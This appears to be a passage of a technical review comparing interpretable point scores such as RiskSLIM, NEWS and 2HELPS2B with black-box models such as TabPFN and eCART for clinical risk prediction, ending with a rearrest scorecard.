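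The average loss depends on the number of bands. If a measurement follows a bell curve, the outcome rises with it in a straight line, and the card gives each band the best possible points, two equal-sized bands keep 64% of the variance that the full measurement explains. Three bands keep 79%, four keep 86% and five keep 90%. A builder can recover most of the loss by adding bands, which makes the card longer. Bands can even predict better than a regression that gives the measurement a single weight, because a card can give points for both very low and very high values, as APACHE II does for heart rate.

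Interactions are harder to fix. In this invented example, a drug protects people who have a certain heart condition and harms people who don't. The table shows the share of people who have a heart attack in each of the four groups of 1,000.

| | Not taking the drug | Taking the drug |
|---|---|---|
| No heart condition | 5% | 10% |
| Heart condition | 30% | 15% |

If a higher total must mean a higher risk, no plain sum can rank these groups correctly. The drug would have to add points to put 10% above 5% among people without the condition, and subtract points to put 15% below 30% among people with it. The best card gives several points for the condition and subtracts one for the drug. Its AUC is 0.67, compared with 0.70 for a model that ranks all four groups correctly. The difference is only 0.03, but the card ranks the half of the population without the condition in the wrong order.

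A builder who knows about this interaction can add a line for people who take the drug without having the condition, and the card will then rank everyone correctly. But interactions are hard to find, because thirty factors form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, far too many for anyone to think through. A flexible model can search for them without anyone specifying which factors to combine.

Cards also tend to leave out trends, notes and images. A systolic blood pressure of 100 may be normal for one patient and a sharp fall for another, but a card that uses only the latest reading gives both the same points. WashU's *Foundation AI model predicts postoperative risks from clinical notes* reports that more than 10% of surgical patients have complications such as pneumonia or blood clots, and describes research on predicting them from the notes staff write before an operation. A card can't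 add up written notes, but software could read them, or a scan, and pass a single finding to the card. The card's loss here is therefore mostly due to its inputs. People could still read the sum, but they couldn't check the software's finding by hand.

### Why a freer model can win or lose

Given the same inputs and complete knowledge of the population, the best unrestricted model is at least as accurate as the best point score, because the unrestricted models include every point score.

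The Brier score shows how much accuracy the restriction can lose. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30%. Predicting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and predicting 50% gives 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-percentage-point error. An unrestricted model can in principle avoid this extra error by giving every kind of patient their true risk, but a scorecard that has to give several kinds of patient the same risk will be wrong for some of them unless their true risks are equal.

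In practice, a model has to learn from a sample. Ten yes/no factors describe 1,024 kinds of patient, so a hospital with 2,000 records has on average about two of each. A model that estimated the risk for each kind separately would often predict 0%, 50% or 100%. A weighted sum has only eleven numbers to estimate, ten weights and a constant, and every record helps to estimate them. Its form may be slightly wrong, but with so little data, the error this causes can be much smaller than the error a more flexible model makes by fitting chance patterns.

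*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) measured this effect in simulated patients whose true risks were known. With 200 patients to learn from, an additive model with curves had an average calibration error of 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the scenario, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 points for a logistic regression adapted for small samples. The additive model was the least accurate of all the methods at this size, even though the true risks in some scenarios followed curves, which matched its form but not the regression's.

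### Models pretrained on other tables

A newer kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, is meant to avoid this problem by learning from other data first. It is a large neural network trained on millions of simulated tables. This training shows it what patterns in such data usually look like, so it has less to learn from the hospital's own records. The user gives it a table of past patients and their outcomes, and it predicts the risk for new patients in one pass, without fitting a new model. The first widely used example was TabPFN. Its second version was designed for up to 10,000 rows and its third for up to a million, according to Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*.

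TabPFN often beats ordinary logistic regression on small clinical datasets. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on eight prediction tasks from a hospital in Jining, China. The table gives the AUCs for four of these tasks, including cryptogenic stroke (stroke with no known cause) and adenomyosis (a disorder of the womb).

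| Task | Patients | TabPFN | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptogenic stroke, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.887 | 0.831 |
| Cryptogenic stroke, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Adenomyosis | 1,192 | 0.901 | 0.887 |
| Deep vein thrombosis in intensive care | 789 | 0.777 | 0.693 |

Both methods had the same information for each task, so these gaps come from the form of the model and how it was trained. They range from zero to 0.084, and a gap of 0.084 would matter to many hospitals. The second row shows that a small sample alone doesn't guarantee an advantage. But all the patients came from one hospital, so the results don't show how either model would perform elsewhere.

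Two other studies show the same spread. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, TabPFN had an average AUC of 0.822, against 0.728 for a logistic regression with the same ten factors, though the sample was small and the results varied considerably between tests. *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning* covers brain bleeding after stroke treatment. On patients from outside the original group, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.955 and logistic regression 0.949, while three existing risk tools had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Since logistic regression achieved nearly all of the improvement over the existing tools, most of it must have come from something other than TabPFN, such as better inputs or a closer match between the patients.

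The advantage shrinks as datasets grow. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, tested TabPFN 2.5 on twelve tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. It beat the best of twelve established methods on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. This was a demanding test for TabPFN, because the researchers picked its best rival for each task after seeing the results. But logistic regression was among the twelve and was never the best. The winners all combined many decision trees, which makes them black boxes too.

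*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Pretrained models were strongest with about 1,000 patients, but beyond about 10,000, neural networks trained only on the hospital records matched or beat several of them. On two large intensive-care databases, models that combine decision trees rose in the rankings, and several other neural networks did worse than logistic regression. A newer version of TabPFN doesn't seem to have changed this. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 had AUCs of 0.792 and 0.759 on the same two databases, while XGBoost, the tree-based program from the previous section, had 0.819 and 0.792.

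Ebrahim tested the newest version, TabPFN-3.5, for calibration instead of ranking, in 48 main scenarios. TabPFN-3.5 was clearly better than the small-sample regression in four, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, so about six events to learn from. In the other 44, the two were equal within a margin fixed in advance. Some scenarios included interactions that the regression could not represent, but calibration is a weak test of whether leaving them out matters. In the invented heart-attack example, a card that ignored the drug and gave everyone with the condition a risk of 22.5% would be perfectly calibrated, though half of those patients have a true risk of 30% and half 15%.

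Ebrahim also found that a rival model, TabICLv2, has a default setting that makes its predictions slightly too extreme, a fault few users would notice. At an event rate of 10% and with 3,000 patients, only 8% to 13% of the simulated samples gave acceptable calibration. Changing the setting raised the share to between 62% and 71%. This supports London's point that testing can find faults in a model nobody can interpret, but a hospital would have to run the test.

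### Net benefit

Neither the AUC nor calibration directly measures whether using a model leads to better decisions. Net benefit tries to do so by giving credit for each true case flagged and taking some away for each false alarm. At a threshold risk of p, it is

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

where N is the number of people. The last term comes from the threshold itself. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% or more is willing to treat nine people who don't need it for every one who does, so each false alarm should count one ninth as much as a true case.

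Suppose a point score used at a 10% threshold finds 60 true cases and raises 180 false alarms among 1,000 patients. Its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.180/9 = 0.040. A black-box model that finds the same 60 cases with only 90 false alarms has a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.090/9 = 0.050. The difference of 0.010 is equivalent to finding ten more true cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. If 80 of the 1,000 patients are true cases, treating everybody has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.920/9, or about −0.022, which is worse than treating nobody.

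This makes the case for accuracy practical, because it puts a value on the false alarms a hospital accepts by choosing the simpler model. It also shows that a higher AUC may not help. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no doctor would use, so a model can raise its AUC by better ranking patients who would get the same treatment anyway. If a doctor treats everyone whose risk is above 10%, distinguishing a 40% risk from a 60% risk doesn't change who gets treated.

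Which model performs best can depend on the decision threshold. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* found that TabPFN had a higher net benefit than the alternatives for predicting kidney injury across a broad range of thresholds. Wu and colleagues, however, found that TabPFN and CatBoost, a tree-based method, did best at thresholds between 30% and 70%. For screening at lower thresholds, they consider plain logistic regression and CatBoost good choices. Many medical decisions, including whether to prescribe anticoagulants, use thresholds in that lower range.

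Supporters of point scores can also use net benefit. Chi and Birbil's method searches for whole-number points that maximize average net benefit over several thresholds the user chooses, with an optional penalty for each extra factor. It also sets a separate cut-off in the total for each threshold, so the points don't have to follow the logistic curve that RiskSLIM uses. They report that the method's scores had high net benefit and were competitive with RiskSLIM, logistic regression and decision trees on several other measures. They don't list a neural network or a tree-based ensemble among the methods they compared, so the results can't show how much benefit a hospital would give up by choosing a point score over one of those models.

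### Alerts and patient outcomes

Net benefit still assumes that flagging a true case helps the patient. Testing that assumption requires studying what happens after a hospital starts using a model, as London recommends. Several hospitals have done this with automated systems that use the electronic record to calculate a patient's risk of deteriorating soon and alert staff when it passes a threshold.

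Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care provider, introduced an alert system for high-risk patients at its northern California hospitals at different times. In 2020 its researchers reported that patients who passed the alert threshold were less likely to die at hospitals already using the system than at those still waiting for it. A 2022 study of another system, eCART, found that mortality among high-risk patients was lower after four hospitals introduced it than before. Neither study assigned patients or hospitals at random. Before-and-after comparisons are especially hard to interpret, because other improvements between the two periods could explain some of the fall in mortality.

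The Epic Deterioration Index, from a large supplier of hospital software, has stronger evidence from a smaller study. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used regression discontinuity to compare patients just above and just below an alert threshold. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only patients above the threshold trigger the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes is probably due to the alert and the staff's response.

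The study took place on four general medical wards of one academic hospital between January 2021 and November 2022. Of 9,938 patients, 963 were in the main analysis. The researchers measured the share of patients who needed an emergency response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. At the threshold, the alert reduced this share by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the main outcome did not include deaths. Staff decide when to call an emergency team, so part of the reduction might reflect a change in those decisions.

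These studies support using automated alerts, but they provide little evidence on whether the alerts need a complex model. In the Epic study, each alert triggered an agreed routine in which nurses and doctors reviewed the patient together. A point score that triggered the same routine might have helped just as much. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning wards to a point score or a more complex model, with the same staff instructions and number of alerts in both groups.

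### Failures an average can hide

Critics reply that the model with the best average accuracy can still be the wrong choice for some patients. Suppose a black-box model classifies 90% of people correctly in a group of 900 and 60% in a group of 100, while a simple score classifies 85% correctly in both. The black-box model is more accurate overall, 87% to 85%, but it makes 25 more mistakes in the smaller group. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this. Testing each group separately would reveal it, if somebody thought to define that group and had enough records from it.

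Models also commonly fail when they are moved to a new hospital. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, the AUC was 0.964 in internal testing, 0.925 on later patients and 0.858 at a different hospital. In *AI-based Postoperative Infection Prediction*, van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues note that researchers rarely test medical AI at several outside hospitals, and that such tests often give poor results. They cite a sepsis model that many hospitals had adopted even though it predicted poorly.

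But some complex models stay accurate in new settings. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) applied the methods of a system developed at a single centre to 508,097 hospital stays at 14 institutions, with accuracy comparable to that of the original models. Simple scores can also lose accuracy on new patients, as CHADS2 did in the ATRIA cohort.

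Ebrahim's tests on real patients suggest that simple models offer little protection against changes in event rates. In one dataset, 80% of the patients used to build the models had died or become dependent on others, compared with 55% of those used to test them. Every model's predicted risks were badly wrong, with an average calibration error of 20 to 22 percentage points for both logistic regression and the pretrained models. Adjusting each model's output with data from 500 local patients reduced the error to between 1.4 and 2.3 points.

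That remedy is much harder to apply to small groups. If 3% of patients have the event, 500 local patients would include about 15 cases, and a group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients would have only one or two, too few to test whether the model works for them. Reading the weights might still reveal an implausible one, so the case for a readable model is stronger for groups this small.

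## How much accuracy point scores lose in medicine

When researchers have given a point score and a black-box model the same medical information, the score's AUC has usually been lower by 0.03 or less. The gap is wider on hospital wards, where the machine-learning alert system eCART had an AUC 0.066 higher than the leading point score's. But eCART used dozens of variables that the score leaves out, so the score's reliance on simple addition probably explains only part of that difference.

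### Regression against machine learning

Most published comparisons with machine learning test logistic regression, which is a weighted sum but not yet a point score. The best-known review of these comparisons is by Christodoulou and colleagues (2019). According to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the review found that machine learning had no advantage in AUC across 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. The review covered data that fit in a table, such as ages and blood tests. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly better for images and free text.

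The 2019 result has some weaknesses. Of the 71 studies in the review, 56 did not report calibration. More than half did not clearly explain how they had tuned their machine-learning models, and poor tuning alone can make a model perform worse. In many studies, "machine learning" also includes any regression with a penalty on its weights. Such a regression is still a weighted sum, so a tie between it and another weighted sum is no evidence about other kinds of model.

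Hu and colleagues explain the tie mainly by the fact that medical datasets are often small and noisy, with a few well-chosen factors that have roughly linear effects. In one study they cite, a random forest could need more than 20 times as many events per factor as regression to perform stably. If 100 strokes in the records were enough for a regression, the forest might need over 2,000. A tie in a small study may therefore not last as hospitals collect more records.

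*Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms* (Lynam, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compared regression with six machine-learning methods at telling type 1 diabetes from type 2. Every method used the same seven facts about 960 British adults with diabetes, including age at diagnosis, body mass index and an antibody test. On 504 people from a separate study, regression had an AUC of 0.95 and the other methods had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. The regression only added up straight-line effects, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the neural network, so the network had learned nearly the same sum.

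The neural network and gradient boosting were better calibrated than regression, which overestimated the risk for people who were already above 85%. That error would rarely change treatment, because untreated type 1 diabetes can kill and a doctor would start insulin at a much lower probability. All seven methods also had a nearly perfect AUC, so there was little room for differences between them on that measure.

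Three recent reviews of single conditions give mixed results.

- *Stroke.* Surgeons sometimes reopen a blocked artery in the brain but the patient still does not recover. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) found an average AUC of 0.83 for regression models that predict this and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine-learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, and the regression results only from 0.78 to 0.87.
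- *Stomach cancer surgery.* *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) covers leaks where the surgeon has rejoined the gut. Machine learning had a pooled AUC of 0.846 and regression 0.775, but only two studies contributed to the first figure and four to the second, and the difference could be chance.
- *Pancreatic cancer.* In *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection* (2026), neural networks did better than regression, and regression did better than random forests. The tests behind this ranking assumed that all the studies were estimating the same AUC, although their results varied far more than chance would explain, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

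These averages cannot separate the effect of a model's form from the effect of its inputs, because the regression and machine-learning models mostly come from different studies, with different patients and different lists of factors. If the teams with the richest data also tend to choose machine learning, it will look more accurate even if its form adds nothing.

A single study that gives every method the same inputs is more useful here, even if it is small. *An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features* (2026) compared ten methods for detecting cancer in women with a thickened womb lining after the menopause, using the same ultrasound and clinical features for all ten. Regression had an AUC of 0.906 on the test patients, and models that combine many trees had AUCs of 0.866 to 0.893. The tree models had reached 0.97 to 0.99 on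 the patients used to build them, so they had fitted a good deal of random variation in those patients' data. Regression's lead over three of the other nine methods was barely statistically significant, and none of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for making nine tests, so it is safer to treat the comparison as a tie.

Point scores may not match regression's good record, because they group measurements into bands, round the weights and usually drop most of the factors. How much accuracy this loses has varied a lot. In the tests by Georgantas and Richiardi described in the fourth section, a score with about 17 rules had an average AUC only 0.005 below that of a regression with the same factors. In the tests by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, the gap between FasterRisk's point scores and regression was 0.04.

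### Deaths in intensive care

Intensive-care units have used point scores since the 1980s, so new methods there compete with strong existing scores. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes GroupFasterRisk, an extension of FasterRisk from the same research group. FasterRisk limits the number of lines on a scorecard. GroupFasterRisk also limits the number of different measurements, so it can split age into five bands and still count it as one variable.

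The researchers built their scores from the records of 30,238 patients in MIMIC III, a database from one Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. The program could choose from 49 variables, all from the first 24 hours in intensive care. They tested the scores on about 109,000 patients in eICU, a database from other American hospitals covering 2014 and 2015. OASIS and SAPS II in the table are older point scores. APACHE IV is a much longer successor to APACHE II, which the second section describes, and APACHE IVa is an updated version of APACHE IV.

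| Score | Variables | AUC, MIMIC III | AUC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | – | 0.871 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | 0.873 |

With ten variables each, the new score beat OASIS by about 0.04 in both databases. Both are point scores, so this gap comes from a better choice of variables and points. The new 15-variable score trailed APACHE IVa by 0.014. That difference reflects both the form of the model and its inputs, because APACHE uses many more variables, including the diagnosis on admission. MIMIC III does not record that diagnosis in a usable form, so the researchers could not calculate APACHE there.

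The table also shows how much accuracy a score loses by using fewer variables. In Boston, going from 15 variables to 40 raised the AUC by 0.022. The variables for every score came from the same set of 49, so this is a loss from form as defined in the first section. At the other hospitals, the same step added only 0.005. Much of the longer score's advantage in Boston evidently did not carry over, so a test within a single hospital can exaggerate how much accuracy a shorter score loses.

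Zhu and colleagues also fitted several black-box models to the same data. Random forests had the highest AUC both when every method could use all 49 variables and when the methods used only the variables in OASIS. The form of the model probably explains these leads, since the methods had the same variables in each comparison. The researchers describe their scores as on par with the black boxes, and point out that the forests contain about a million numbers while their own scores contain at most 82.

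Regression, random forests and boosted trees all had significantly higher AUCs with 14 variables chosen by GroupFasterRisk than with those in OASIS. A hospital using OASIS could therefore improve its predictions by measuring different variables, even if it kept the same type of model.

Few people could use even the 15-variable score in their heads. It contains about 50 numbers, and its risk table goes up to 109 points. A 78-year-old on a ventilator gets 11 points for age and 9 for the ventilator. A slowest breathing rate of 15 a minute adds 5 points, and a highest level of 30 for urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, adds another 5. That makes 30 points, with eleven variables still to look up. A total of 50 corresponds to a 12.7% risk of death, and 67 to a 50% risk. A doctor can check any line of this score, but in practice a computer would add it up. Its accuracy is not good evidence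 that a five-line card would be as accurate.

Being able to read the score helped the researchers correct it. In the Boston records, patients with the lowest possible consciousness score, 3, appeared to be at lower risk than patients with a score of 6. This makes no medical sense, and the pattern may have appeared because staff record heavily sedated patients as unresponsive. The researchers therefore required the points for consciousness and three other variables to only rise or only fall as the variable increased. On the eICU patients, the AUC rose slightly for all three new scores, for example from 0.840 to 0.844 with ten variables, so this medically based rule did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it slightly.

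The published calibration figures are much less convincing. In eICU, SAPS II predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred and APACHE IV about 40% too many, while the 15-variable score was within 5% for both men and women. But Zhu and colleagues had first used 2,000 eICU patients to adjust the risks their own scores predicted, and they seem to have used the older scores as published. Ebrahim's tests in the previous section showed how much such an adjustment can improve any model, so the comparison is weak evidence of which score was better to begin with.

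Results for rival programs also depend on who runs the test. Zhu and colleagues found that AutoScore, the earlier program that rounds a regression, was substantially less accurate than GroupFasterRisk. At some score lengths its AUC was below 0.5, so it ranked patients worse than guessing would. But Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues found that AutoScore did better than FasterRisk on their own tasks. Each team was presenting its own new method, so a comparison by researchers without a competing method would be more persuasive.

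### Seizures in hospital patients

The 2HELPS2B score is the clearest case of a short, optimised scorecard that has performed well on new patients. Some very ill patients have seizures with no visible signs, which staff can detect only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals want to know which patients need it for a whole day.

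Rudin and Ustun built the score with RiskSLIM from 5,427 recordings and 87 candidate variables. It gives 2 points for brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be the beginning of a seizure. It gives 1 point for each of the following:

- isolated spikes or sharp waves
- any of three particular repeating patterns
- a repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second
- fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern
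- an earlier seizure, known or suspected

The name abbreviates the six items, so a doctor who remembers it knows most of the scorecard. The score's average AUC in cross-validation was 0.819.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.804, and the calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. Neither the change in AUC nor the rise in calibration error was statistically significant.

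| Points | Printed risk of a seizure | Observed, original recordings | Observed, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The printed risks were slightly too low for the new patients at every total of 1 or more. Seizures were more common in this group, at 22% compared with about 14% of the original recordings, so a small shift in this direction is unsurprising. The errors are modest for a card with whole-number points, especially points as coarse as RiskSLIM's.

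The main test was easier than real prediction because the researchers scored each patient on the whole recording, which could include patterns that appeared after a seizure had begun. They therefore repeated the test using only the first hour and left out patients who had a seizure during that hour. The calibration error was almost unchanged at 4.2%. Later seizures occurred in 3.1% of patients with 0 points, 12.0% of those with 1 point and 26.6% of those with 2 or more. Based on these results, the researchers suggest stopping the recording after one hour for patients with 0 points, and recording for at least 12 hours for those with 1 point and 24 hours for those with 2 or more.

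The test was not fully independent, because some of the score's developers took part in it. Nearly half of the patients came from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose staff had helped create the score. Emory University supplied different patients to each study.

Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared 2HELPS2B with a neural network and an elastic net (a regression with penalties on its weights) in *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*. The AUC was 0.85 for the network, 0.84 for the elastic net and 0.83 for 2HELPS2B. In a second analysis that used only the first hour of each recording, the AUCs were 0.82, 0.82 and 0.81. The gap of 0.01 to 0.02 between the network and 2HELPS2B is probably due to the card's form, and the elastic net's results suggest that much of it comes from using fewer terms and rounding the weights.

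The gap made little difference to the decision the hospitals cared about. In the first analysis, 97% of the patients each model labelled low-risk had no seizure. The card also labelled the largest share of patients low-risk, so it would have freed the most equipment for others. Running RiskSLIM again produced the same six-item card, which suggests that its items were not chosen by chance.

Part of the card's accuracy comes from the specialists who read the EEG. Before the card can be scored, a specialist has to turn hours of brain waves into six yes/no answers, which involves most of the difficult pattern recognition. A neural network working from the raw signal might find patterns that specialists don't record, but a comparison based on their reports can't measure how much accuracy those patterns would add.

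Rudin and Ustun also used the seizure data to compare RiskSLIM with rounding. In a controlled test, RiskSLIM's calibration error was 2.5%, compared with 3.7% for rounding the regression weights directly and 11.5% for multiplying them before rounding. The last figure is so high because of how the risk table converts points to risk. In their example, the card with multiplied weights has the same three items as the directly rounded card and exactly five times the points, but its risk table treats each point as if it still had its old effect. The risk therefore jumps from 7.6% at 12.5 points to 50% at 15. Dividing the total by five first, as a builder normally would, gives 38% at 12.5 points. The fairer comparison is therefore 2.5% with 3.7%, a real but much smaller advantage for RiskSLIM.

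### Early warnings on hospital wards

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate on an ordinary ward, and a delay in noticing this makes them more likely to die. Many hospitals watch for it with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which Britain's National Health Service uses widely. NEWS gives 0 to 3 points for each of six observations: breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature, systolic blood pressure, heart rate and alertness. It adds 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen. A patient on extra oxygen who takes 22 breaths a minute, with a blood oxygen level of 95% and a heart rate of 95, scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 if the other observations are normal.

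NEWS is a strong example of a simple point score. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, compared five simple scoring tools in about 1.5 million stays at 28 American hospitals. NEWS had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.87 for predicting death in hospital. Two tools designed for patients with infections, qSOFA and SIRS, had AUCs of about 0.78 and 0.76, and NEWS was more accurate than both even among patients with suspected infections. The researchers left out machine learning because many hospitals lack the electronic records it needs.

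*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared point scores with machine learning on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. In 16,693 of these stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The models had to predict whether either event would happen within 24 hours. They included eCART, which uses gradient-boosted trees, and the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary model whose effect on patients the previous section described.

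To compare alerts, the researchers set two thresholds for each model. The moderate threshold gave each model about the same sensitivity as a NEWS total of 5, and the high threshold gave each about the same specificity as a total of 7. They matched these rates on single observations, but the table counts whole hospital stays, so the rates match only approximately there.

| | eCART | NEWS | Epic index |
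|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.829 | 0.808 |
| Moderate threshold: stays with an alert | 73,761 | 115,301 | 121,471 |
| Moderate threshold: deteriorations caught | 13,989 | 14,055 | 13,685 |
| High threshold: stays with an alert | 46,682 | 51,491 | 37,996 |
| High threshold: deteriorations caught | 12,711 | 11,238 | 8,967 |

At the moderate threshold, eCART alerted staff to 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and caught 66 fewer deteriorations, or about 630 fewer alerts for each extra deterioration missed. NEWS flagged about eight patients for every one who deteriorated, and eCART about five. At the high threshold, eCART raised 4,809 fewer alerts and caught 1,473 more deteriorations. These differences would matter to a hospital because staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them.

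NEWS had one advantage at the moderate threshold, where its first alert came a median of 31 hours before the patient deteriorated, compared with 22 hours for eCART. This is partly because a score that raises more alerts tends to raise the first one sooner. The 22 hours eCART gave is probably still enough time to act. At the high threshold, eCART gave 11 hours of warning, NEWS gave 8, and the Epic index gave one.

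Two of the nine authors, Edelson and Churpek, hold a patent on eCART that pays them royalties, and Edelson also owns shares in the company AgileMD. eCART had the highest AUC at all seven hospitals, leading NEWS by 0.054 to 0.085, so the finding doesn't depend on one unusual site. But all seven belong to one health system in the north-eastern United States, and the researchers calculated both scores afterwards from stored records. A replication by people with no financial stake in eCART would make the size of the gap more certain.

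The result for the Epic index is less settled. NEWS had a higher AUC at all seven hospitals, which supports the first section's point that secrecy does not make a model accurate. But the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in two of the three earlier American university studies that Edelson and colleagues discuss, those at Michigan and Vanderbilt. The studies defined deterioration differently. At Vanderbilt, for example, it included calls to an emergency response team. If staff could see the Epic score when they decided whether to call, a high score might have prompted a call that then counted as a correct prediction.

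The same problem could affect the Yale comparison in either direction, because the Epic index was in use there during the study. A high score might have led staff to move a patient to intensive care, making the index look accurate. It might also have led to early treatment that prevented the move, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. The effect was probably small, because results were similar at hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and hospitals that didn't. Epic has not published a peer-reviewed account of how it developed the index, so it is hard to say why the index did worse than a score calculated by hand from seven observations.

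### How much of the ward gap comes from the sum

Edelson and colleagues suggest two reasons for eCART's lead. Its boosted trees can handle interactions and missing values, and its inputs include dozens of facts that NEWS does not use, especially trends. None of the other five models in the study uses the highest breathing rate or the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which are two of the most important inputs in eCART.

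Using trends probably prevents many false alarms. A patient with long-standing atrial fibrillation may have a heart rate of 115 all week, and NEWS gives 2 points at every check although nothing has changed. A model that also uses yesterday's heart rate can treat the patient as stable. A point score could also account for trends with an extra line, such as a point for a heart rate at least 20 beats per minute above yesterday's average. A nurse could look up that average, although a computer would do it more reliably.

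A third possible reason is that NEWS may not be the best possible point score. Its points are the same everywhere, and the researchers did not refit them to the Yale patients. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), another point score that people can add up by hand, had an AUC of 0.757 in the same study. That is 0.072 below NEWS, a slightly larger gap than the one between NEWS and eCART. MEWS leaves out whether a patient is receiving extra oxygen, the most important variable in eCART. Two point scores can evidently differ in accuracy as much as a point score and a black box, and the GroupFasterRisk results show that a better choice of variables and points can raise the AUC by about 0.04.

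The tests with equal inputs allow a rough guess at how much of the Yale gap is due to the model's form. Boosted trees beat Georgantas and Richiardi's point scores by at most 0.025, and the neural network beat 2HELPS2B by at most 0.02. If form had a similar effect on the Yale wards, it would explain less than half of the 0.066 gap, and the rest would come from the extra inputs and from how well NEWS's points suit these patients. Form could matter more, because dozens of inputs allow many more interactions than a handful. The gap was also larger for atrial fibrillation in the second section, where a flexible model beat the linear model behind the card by 0.08, though it also used four more factors.

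Researchers could largely settle the question for the wards by fitting two more models: boosted trees on the seven observations in NEWS, and an optimised point score on eCART's full list of inputs. If the trees did little better than NEWS while the new score came close to 0.895, hospitals could get most of eCART's accuracy from a model their staff can read. If the new score stayed near 0.83, most of eCART's advantage would come from interactions between inputs, which a longer list of points would not capture.

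## How much accuracy point scores lose in predicting reoffending

For most kinds of rearrest, optimised point scores have had AUCs at most 0.03 lower than those of black-box models using the same criminal records. The clearest exception is arrest for murder or manslaughter, where the gap was 0.08. But no kind of model predicts reoffending very well. In the main study, the best AUC for each kind of rearrest was between 0.70 and 0.78, whereas NEWS, which nurses can add up by hand, reached 0.83 on the Yale wards.

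### A five-line card for rearrest

The first section described a yes/no rule for predicting whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Rudin and Ustun also used RiskSLIM to make a scorecard that estimates the risk of arrest over the same period.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 more |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
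| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man released at 22 with six prior arrests, none of them for a misdemeanour or under a local ordinance, gets 1 point for having at least two arrests, 1 more for having at least five and 1 for his age. His total is 3, and his printed risk is 88.1%. A man of 45 with the same record loses a point for his age instead of gaining one, so he scores 1. This card puts his risk of arrest at 50%, whereas the yes/no rule predicts no arrest because he has no misdemeanour arrest to add a point.

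The third line of the card, an arrest under a local ordinance, applied to only about 1% of the prisoners in the data, though 91% of those prisoners were arrested again. For nearly everyone, the card uses only age and number of arrests.

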